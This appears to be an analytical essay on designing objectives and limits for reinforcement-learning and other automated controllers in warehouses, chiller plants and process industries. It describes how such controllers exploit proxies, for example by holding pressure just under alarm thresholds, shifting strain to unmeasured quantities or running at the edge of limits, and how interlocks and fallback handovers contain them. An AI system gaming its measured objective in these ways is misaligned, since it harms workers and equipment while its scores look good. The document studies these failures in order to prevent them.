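Because injuries are rare, safety specialists look for leading indicators, signs of danger that appear before anyone is hurt, such as alarms, interlock trips and near misses. The INGAA Foundation (2024), a pipeline industry group, argues that construction companies need such indicators to make substantial progress against serious injuries and deaths. Refineries and chemical plants have also used safety indicators more since the Texas City explosion, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery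 explosion*.

If the 500-person site has 300 near misses a year, it could detect a doubling in about 12 days instead of two years. But this helps only if near misses rise and fall with the harm they are meant to track. Hallowell and colleagues' findings cast doubt on the old assumption that minor and serious injuries occur in fixed ratios and share the same causes. Near misses may be no better a guide to deaths than minor injuries are.

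Each indicator can also improve without anyone becoming safer. If a controller loses reward whenever a high-pressure alarm sounds, it can hold the pressure just below the alarm threshold, where a small disturbance could set off the alarm. Engineers can also reduce the number of alarms by raising the threshold. Interlock trips are harder to dispute, but a bypassed interlock never trips, so a plant that counts trips should also count the hours each interlock spends bypassed.

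Near-miss counts have the opposite problem from alarms, because they depend on people choosing to report. Amazon says that in 2023 it acted on more than 200,000 pieces of feedback from an app where workers report hazards, near misses and incidents and suggest improvements. Managers rewarded for lowering that number could do so within a week by discouraging reports. More near-miss reports can mean that a site is more dangerous or that its workers have started to trust the reporting system, so the number shouldn't be part of any reward, whether for a manager or a controller.

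Injury counts are open to the same pressure. SHP's *Safety Metrics*, an article in a British trade magazine, says organisations fail to report about half of recordable incidents to regulators. The definition also leaves room for judgment, since an injury that a company treats with first aid alone may never become recordable. The Senate committee accuses Amazon's on-site clinics of delaying outside care in ways that reduce the count. Amazon denies this and says a federal investigation of its records found only small clerical errors. Optimising the count is dangerous because reporting can change at the same time as the risk. If injuries double while the share reported falls from 80% to 40%, the count stays the same.

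Exposure measures avoid much of this because they record the physical demands and hazards of work before anyone is injured. They include the number of lifts, the weight lifted and the time spent near moving machinery. A computer can update them every minute, which is fast enough to guide a controller. Amazon already uses a simple version. Its software directs workers to pick and stow items between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and the company reports that this reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5%.

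Engineers have to choose an exposure measure carefully, since a controller can shift the strain to whatever the measure leaves out. If only the number of picks is limited, it could give each worker fewer but heavier items. A daily limit also allows dangerous bursts of work. With a limit of 1,940 picks, someone who picks 400 items an hour would reach it in less than five hours and could then stop for the rest of the shift. Adding an hourly limit would prevent that, and measuring the force on the back would account for heavy items.

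Fixed exposure limits don't depend on injury reports once they are in place, but someone has to set them. The United States has no federal ergonomics standard to copy. The New Republic's *Amazon Warehouses Are Relentless, Dangerous Workplaces* explains that Congress repealed one in 2001 under a law that also bars OSHA from issuing a substantially similar rule. A company that chooses its own limit can loosen it when orders pile up.

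### Should an injury have a price?

A company could still include injuries in its profit formula by estimating how much each action raises the chance of one and multiplying by a price. Suppose a picker has a 1 in 4,000 chance of a back injury on each shift, and an extra 100 picks raises that chance by 0.8%, in line with Elderwand's lower estimate. The extra picks then add a 1 in 500,000 chance of injury, which comes to 20 cents at a price of $100,000 per injury. A controller would assign the extra picks whenever they earned more than that. With 1,000 pickers each working 250 shifts a year, this would cause one more injury every two years, far too few to notice in the records.

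There are good arguments for stating a price. Every limit trades some harm for output, since only stopping work would remove the risk altogether. A cap of 1,940 picks allows more strain than one of 1,690, the lower end of the range where Elderwand found strain above the recommended level. An explicit price shows workers and regulators the company's trade-off, so they can object to it. It also keeps a company from spending millions to prevent one injury at one plant while neglecting a cheap precaution at another. Even within a limit, a price discourages a controller from adding risk that it would otherwise ignore.

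The arguments against including harm in a measured objective are stronger for people than for machines. The owner who gains from running a compressor hard also pays to repair it, but when a picker's back gives out, the company keeps the extra output and the picker suffers the pain. The prices a company can look up are also poor guides to the harm. A controller that used fines as its price would hardly slow down, because the fines are so small. According to the Senate committee, OSHA proposed penalties of less than $300,000 in total for more than 50 violations by Amazon over two years, an average of under $6,000 each.

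Pricing harm also requires estimating its probability, which is usually the least reliable number in the formula when the harm is rare. If the chance of injury is five times the estimate, the extra 100 picks should cost $1 instead of 20 cents. For explosions, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, and an optimiser would tend to exploit the error.

A reasonable compromise is to limit exposure first and then charge for it below the limit:

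maximise: profit − (price × exposure)

subject to: exposure ≤ limit

For warehouse work, exposure could be the calculated force on each worker's back. Even a rough penalty on exposure would give the controller some reason to keep it below the limit, so that it would not use all the relief from more rest or a better workstation to increase speed. The workers who carry the risk should have a say in both the limit and the penalty, and the company should lower the limit if they report pain at a pace the limit allows.

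For explosions and toxic releases, a company should rely on fixed limits on quantities such as pressure and liquid level, backed by interlocks, instead of including a price for these accidents in the objective.

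## Can constraints and safety systems protect what the reward omits?

Engineers can forbid a harm even when they don't know how heavily the reward should penalize it. A cooling plant's reward can count only electricity use, provided that separate limits keep the building cool and stop the chillers from starting too often. Such limits work well for harms that engineers can name and instruments can detect quickly, but much less well for slow damage and harms that nobody thought to list.

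### The price inside a limit

A controller with limits solves a constrained problem:

maximise: expected total reward

subject to: lowest setting ≤ action ≤ highest setting, at every step

and: predicted reading ≤ limit

A controller can always obey limits on its own actions. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Co-Design and Operation of Chiller and Thermal Energy Storage* (Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues, 2026) recalculates such limits every hour for a simulated chiller with a cold-water store. Suppose a building needs 800 kWh of cooling in the next hour, the store can supply 300, and the chiller can make at most 700. The program rules out any chiller load below 71% of its maximum (500 ÷ 700). With a limit on a later reading, such as a temperature, the controller can only rule out actions it predicts will break the limit, and the prediction may be wrong.

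A limit that restricts the controller has a shadow price, which is the extra reward the controller could earn if the limit were one unit looser. The λ in Skogestad's back-off formula is a shadow price. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calculates one for a simulated factory with a carbon budget. Making a unit with dirty energy costs 2 and emits 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while making it with clean energy costs 5 and emits 0.5 tonnes. Switching a unit to clean energy therefore adds 3 to the cost and avoids 2.5 tonnes, or 1.20 per tonne, which is the shadow price the survey reports for the budget.

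If the engineers charged the controller for emissions instead, a price of 1.00 per tonne would be too low to make clean energy worthwhile for any unit, and the factory would exceed its emissions budget. At 1.40, the factory would use clean energy for everything and cut emissions further than required. A limit is safer here because a small error in the price changes the whole plan.

An RL controller that had to learn to obey the limit by finding the price through trial and error emitted 28.4 tonnes on average over ten training runs, within the budget of 31.35. But the standard error was 3.6 tonnes, which means that single runs typically differed from the average by about 11 tonnes, so some of them probably exceeded the budget.

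Limits don't remove the need to choose weights, because a plant sometimes can't meet them all. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump. They either charged the controller for each degree-hour outside the comfort range (a soft limit) or required it to stay inside (a hard limit). The house had no cooling and could start a test outside the range, so no controller could obey the hard limit throughout. Both MPC and RL therefore implemented the hard limit as a very large penalty weight. The results are averages over three two-week tests:

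| Controller | Energy (kWh per m²) | Discomfort (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, soft limit with the largest weight tested in both methods | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| MPC, hard limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| RL (SAC), soft limit with the same weight | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| RL (SAC), hard limit | 2.81 | 7.5 |

The hard limit raised energy use by 7% with MPC and by 33% with the RL controller. For the whole 192-square-metre house, moving from the soft limit to the hard one took about 13 kWh of extra energy for each degree-hour outside the range that MPC avoided, and about 25 kWh with RL. At much lower weights, avoiding a degree-hour took less than 1 kWh. An engineer who sets a hard limit makes this choice for the residents, few of whom would knowingly pay for 25 kWh to avoid an hour at one degree too cold.

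Setting the weight too low is worse. At the lowest weights, the controllers never turned on the heating, and discomfort reached 2,390 degree-hours. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review that found, across 79 heating and cooling studies, 68 reward formulas whose weights researchers had chosen by trial and error.

Laidlaw and colleagues say that constrained RL "simply shifts the difficulty" from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. That is fair, but the new task can be easier. A manager who can't say in advance how many kilowatt-hours a degree of comfort is worth may still be able to decide whether to keep the present limit if told that it costs €40 an hour. Shadow prices provide such figures for every limit that has been specified, but not for one that was left out.

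### The DeepMind, Google and Trane trials

The cooling trials that Luo and colleagues ran with Trane are the best-documented test on real equipment of a simple reward combined with many constraints. DeepMind and Google had already used a similar algorithm to cool Google's data centres, where demand is fairly steady. The trials with Trane took place at a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. These sites were harder to control because demand changed with the number of people inside and each plant had several chillers to coordinate.

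The reward counted only energy, so nearly everything else that the owners wanted had to go into the 59 limits on actions and 24 limits on later readings. Because the team could neither get people to name penalties nor guarantee future readings, it settled on a rule that keeps an action only if:

predicted reading + disagreement among the models ≤ limit

Ten neural networks made each prediction, and their disagreement was the standard deviation of their predictions. If the limit is 45°F and the networks predict 44.6°F on average, the controller may take the action when they disagree by 0.3°F but not when they disagree by 0.5°F. The margin therefore grows in unfamiliar conditions. It doesn't protect against an error that all ten networks share, and networks trained on the same data can easily share one.

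The limits took a lot of work to write. One temperature limit combined several nested minimums and maximums of other readings and of values chosen by the facility manager. Managers had never had to write their rules in a form that a program could use. The team discovered that some limits were too tight when they left the RL controller with no permitted action, or when the incumbent controller did something sensible that the RL controller was forbidden to do. The incumbent also broke some of the limits, so they didn't match how people had been running the plant.

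These checks catch limits that are too tight but not limits that are missing, because a missing limit leaves the controller with plenty of permitted actions and probably a better energy score. To find a missing limit, engineers have to look for things the RL controller does that the incumbent never did, then ask whether there was a reason the incumbent didn't do them. The team regularly compared the two controllers' decisions, partly to understand where the savings came from.

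The learned controller made few of the decisions that most directly affect chiller wear. One rule stopped chillers from turning on and off more than once every two hours. Before stopping a chiller, a controller therefore has to predict whether the others can carry the load for the next two hours, but the learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team wrote rules by hand to choose how many chillers ran, and left the remaining settings to the learned model. The RL controller also could not balance the chillers' running hours over several weeks. Even with these measures, the two-hour rule allows up to 12 cycles a day, and an energy total doesn't measure how many of them a plant uses.

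The building's own system checked each command and could change it before it reached the equipment. Control returned automatically to the existing controller if the RL controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or produced no action, and people on either side could also switch the RL controller off. After some of these handovers, an operator had to flip a switch before the RL controller could resume.

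The two controllers ran on alternate days. The team discarded the first two hours after each switch, so that cold water left by one controller wasn't credited to the other, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand. Trane had tuned the existing controller beforehand, so the savings of 9% and 13% might be larger at an average plant. But the trials took place between the hottest and coldest parts of the year, and the savings were smaller in hot weather with heavy demand, when the machines run near full capacity and there is less to optimise. Savings over a full year could therefore be lower in a hot climate.

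Later projects have kept much of this design. The Fadhili gas plant kept its existing safety functions, and the ETA Research Factory kept its old rules as a fallback.

Some studies also still leave wear out of the reward. In Srinivasa and colleagues' study, the reward consists of the electricity bill and a penalty for unmet cooling, which need only be "sufficiently large". They assume that maintenance costs 2% of the equipment's purchase price each year, rising with inflation. With their inflation and discount rates, that adds up over 30 years to about half the purchase price in today's money. Because this figure doesn't depend on how often the controller changes the chiller's load, leaving maintenance out of the reward doesn't change any decision. In a real plant, some of the maintenance cost would depend on how the controller ran the chiller.

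### Life at the edge

When moving towards a limit increases the reward, a controller will tend to operate close to that limit, as happened with the moisture limit on milk powder and the speed cap in the earlier machine example.

Running near a limit also makes the safety interlocks act more often. Suppose an interlock shuts down a reactor at 200°C. Disturbances that raise the temperature by 10°C or more happen about once a year, and ones of 20°C or more happen about once a decade. Operators have always run the reactor at 180°C, so the interlock has to act about once a decade. A new controller with a limit of 190°C runs at 190°C because the reaction is faster there, and the interlock now has to act about once a year.

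The risk follows from a short formula:

accidents per year = demands on the interlock per year × chance that it fails when needed

If the interlock fails on 1 demand in 100, an increase from one demand a decade to one a year raises the expected accident rate from one in 1,000 years to one in 100, even though nobody has altered the interlock or broken a limit. Each shutdown loses production, so a profit formula gives the controller some reason to avoid them, but with one shutdown a year it would take decades to learn how much each degree affects the shutdown rate. Engineers should calculate that effect from the physics and set the controller's limit accordingly.

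Constraints restrict the controller only on the quantities they cover. At one stage, Luo and colleagues had 176 readings to choose from, of which at most 24 could have had limits. Most of the others presumably didn't need one. But a controller can meet a limit on one quantity by making another worse, and some harms, such as a slow leak past a seal, may not show up in any of the 176 readings.

### Protection layers and operating windows

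The process industries have formal methods for deciding which limits to set, whatever kind of controller runs the plant. IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in process plants, covers sudden hazards such as overpressure. Engineers estimate how often a dangerous event would begin, then count the independent layers that could stop it, such as an alarm with an operator's response, an interlock and a relief valve. The standard grades interlocks by how rarely they fail on demand. For an interlock needed no more than about once a year, the lowest grade allows 1 failure in every 10 to 100 demands, and the next allows 1 in every 100 to 1,000.

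The calculation is valid only if the layers are independent. If an interlock uses the same temperature sensor as the controller, one bad reading can make both fail. An inaccurate thermometer may have been the reason for the 47°F setpoint in the cooling trials, and an interlock wired to it would have had the same error. To keep the layers independent, a learned controller should also have no way to change an interlock's settings.

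The calculation also assumes a certain frequency of demands on the reactor's interlock. A grade that is adequate for one demand a decade might be too low for one a year. A new optimiser could change that frequency even if it never touches the safety system, so a company that installs one should repeat the analysis.

API 584, a recommended practice from the American Petroleum Institute, describes integrity operating windows, which are limits on quantities such as temperature, flow speed and chemical composition that affect how quickly pipes and vessels deteriorate. Exceeding a critical limit requires immediate action because the metal could fail soon. A standard limit allows more time, since damage builds up only if the plant stays outside it for long. Informational limits help specialists follow slower trends.

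In an amine unit like the one at Fadhili, a window could cap the acid gas that each litre of solution carries. That would address one worry about saving steam there, that a controller would cut circulation without regard to corrosion.

Operating windows still allow slow damage. Suppose a pipe has 3 mm of metal to spare. It loses 0.1 mm a year in the middle of its window, where operators have usually run it, and 0.25 mm a year at the edge. The pipe would last 30 years in the middle and 12 at the edge, though both are within the limits. If inspections are ten years apart because the schedule assumed the slower rate, the next one could find that 2.5 mm has gone. An interlock can't help, because the process never crosses a limit.

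A budget suits this kind of damage better than a fixed edge:

metal lost this year ≤ 0.15 mm

The controller could then choose the most profitable third of the year to run at the edge, and run under the usual conditions for the rest. The pipe would last 20 years. The budget's shadow price would be in euros per millimetre, so the owner could compare it with the cost of a new pipe. Kallappa and colleagues applied the same idea to a simulated power plant by limiting the total damage from each manoeuvre.

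The standard constraint in constrained RL limits an expected total, so it works well for a budget such as the amount of metal that can be lost to corrosion. It is poorly suited to preventing explosions, because a policy can satisfy the limit on average and still cause one. Metal loss between inspections is hard to estimate, so the reliability of a corrosion budget depends on the accuracy of the corrosion model behind it.

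### Ranking the limits

When a plant can't satisfy every limit at once, someone has to decide which limits matter most. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* describes a controller that uses a ranked list of hard constraints to run four chillers serving nine buildings at an Australian university. At each step, the controller applies the penalty for the highest-ranked constraint that is broken. Power use counts only when all the constraints are met.

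Ranking requires less information from managers than pricing does. They have to say that meeting the buildings' cooling demand matters more than saving power, but not by how many kilowatt-hours. The drawback is that the program ignores everything further down the list while a higher constraint is broken. During a heatwave in which the water stays too warm, a controller with this reward could start and stop chillers any number of times without penalty.

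The researchers made the energy balance (supplying as much cooling as the buildings need) and the temperature of the returning water hard constraints because these had proved hardest to satisfy in experiments. That is a sensible way to get a controller to learn, but a limit that is easy to satisfy on most days can still be the one that protects an expensive machine. The researchers used only soft penalties for frequent switching and for the minimum load on each chiller.

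Over a two-month evaluation, the controller used 66.5 MWh, 28% less than the 92.4 MWh used under the rule-based controller. It ran the chillers below their minimum load more often than the rule-based controller did, but only briefly and when demand was very low. This is expected from the ranking, which put meeting demand above maintaining the minimum load.

Higher chiller efficiency probably explains less than half of the saving. Average efficiency, measured as cooling delivered per unit of electricity, rose from 8.03 to 8.81, which alone would cut energy use by about 9%. Most of the remaining saving would have to come from producing about a fifth less cooling. The researchers say their controller matched supply to demand more accurately, so the old one may have been overcooling the buildings. But the new controller plans from a forecast of demand, and if the forecast is too low, some of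 the saving came from not supplying cooling that people needed. The paper describes no live trial that would settle this.

### Staying close to the old controller

Ranking and pricing both require a list of harms. Another approach is to keep the new controller's behavior close to the old one's, on the theory that years of ordinary operation have shown that behavior to be tolerable. If the old controller never ran a pump hard enough to damage it, a new one that behaves similarly probably won't either, even if nobody has written down a limit.

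Laidlaw and colleagues prove a version of this. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true objective under the incumbent, and let D measure how far the new controller changes the share of time the plant spends in each state and action. Then:

true gain ≥ (1 ÷ r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)]

Each gain is expressed in units of how much its measure normally varies. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, power use normally varies by 30 kW, and the incumbent runs a machine fast 20% of the time and slowly 80%. If a new controller runs it fast 40% of the time and changes nothing else, D is 0.25, and the controller has to save more than 9 kW before the theorem guarantees any true gain. At 60% fast running, D is 1 and the controller has to save more than 18 kW. If the new controller does something the incumbent never did, the theorem gives no guarantee.

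The measure of closeness matters. In the insulin simulator, a controller can give only slightly less insulin than usual at every step and still look much like the old one, while the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Comparing the conditions that a controller reaches, as well as its actions, catches this. The scores below are true rewards, so higher is better:

| Simulator | Existing policy | Close in actions only | Close in conditions and actions | Trained on the true reward |
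|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Without any penalty for departing from the existing policy, all three controllers did far worse than that policy. When the penalty kept them close to it in both the conditions they encountered and the actions they took, all three outperformed it. The traffic and insulin controllers achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. The pandemic controller achieved only about 11%, because the best policy was very different from the existing one.

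These results somewhat overstate the method's performance. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the results for the one that did best on the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody could choose this way in practice, because the true reward is unknown. A plant would have to guess the correlation too. Liu and colleagues also found that the original method still visited some states that the existing policy never reached, because the network that measured closeness was trained too little. Training it longer reduced the problem.

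Strictly requiring an RL controller to stay with a rule-based incumbent's actions can also rule out improvements. In the cooling trials, the old controller kept the tower water setpoint constant, and the RL controller saved energy partly by choosing colder water, which such a rule would have prevented. Comparing only the plant conditions under the two controllers is less restrictive, since cool weather may already have produced colder water on some days under the old one. Laidlaw and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds for this comparison if the reward doesn't depend directly on the action.

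A penalty for unfamiliar conditions is probably most useful as a temporary measure. A plant could start with a strong penalty, inspect the equipment, and relax the penalty only where the inspection found nothing wrong.

### Writing goals in words

Some mistakes in an objective arise because intentions are hard to turn into formulas. *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks* (Zhao and Campos, 2021) describes a goal language that Microsoft built for industrial users. A process engineer writes goals with five verbs: reach, drive, avoid, minimize and maximize. For a chiller, the goals might be to minimize power below 600 kW and avoid water above 7°C. A program then turns the goals into a reward.

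The reward depends on each goal's margin, which is the distance between a measurement and its limit. If the water is at 6.5°C, the temperature goal has a margin of 0.5, and if the plant draws 560 kW, the power goal has a margin of 40. When an engineer joins goals with "and", the score is the smallest margin, here 0.5. This score rewards the controller for moving away from a limit instead of settling beside it, while an ordinary constraint doesn't.

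The same rule, which takes the smallest margin as the score, can also weight the goals implicitly through their units. With margins of 0.5°C for water temperature and 40 kW for power, the score is 0.5. Saving another 10 kW would leave it unchanged, while cooling the water by 0.1°C would raise it to 0.6, even if that took an extra 10 kW. If the engineer had written the power goal in megawatts, its margin would be 0.04 and power would determine the score instead. The engineer therefore has to put the margins on a common scale, and choosing that scale is much like choosing weights. Zhao and Campos acknowledge that taking the minimum masks the other goals and mention newer formulas that could replace it.

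Researchers now also use large language models for this work. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) covers using them to design rewards, and *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) reviews their use in running heating and cooling. In a plant, drafting the formula is probably the smaller part of the problem, since an energy reward takes one line. Luo and colleagues struggled with the list of limits.

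A language model could help by describing situations instead of writing rules. Facility managers recognised unacceptable situations well but struggled to list them all, so a model could give them several hundred short descriptions of how the plant might run and ask which ones they would stop. Engineers could then check whether the written limits forbid each situation the managers rejected. If a manager rejects one in which bubbles form in a pump, and the plant has no instrument to detect them, the engineers know to buy one.
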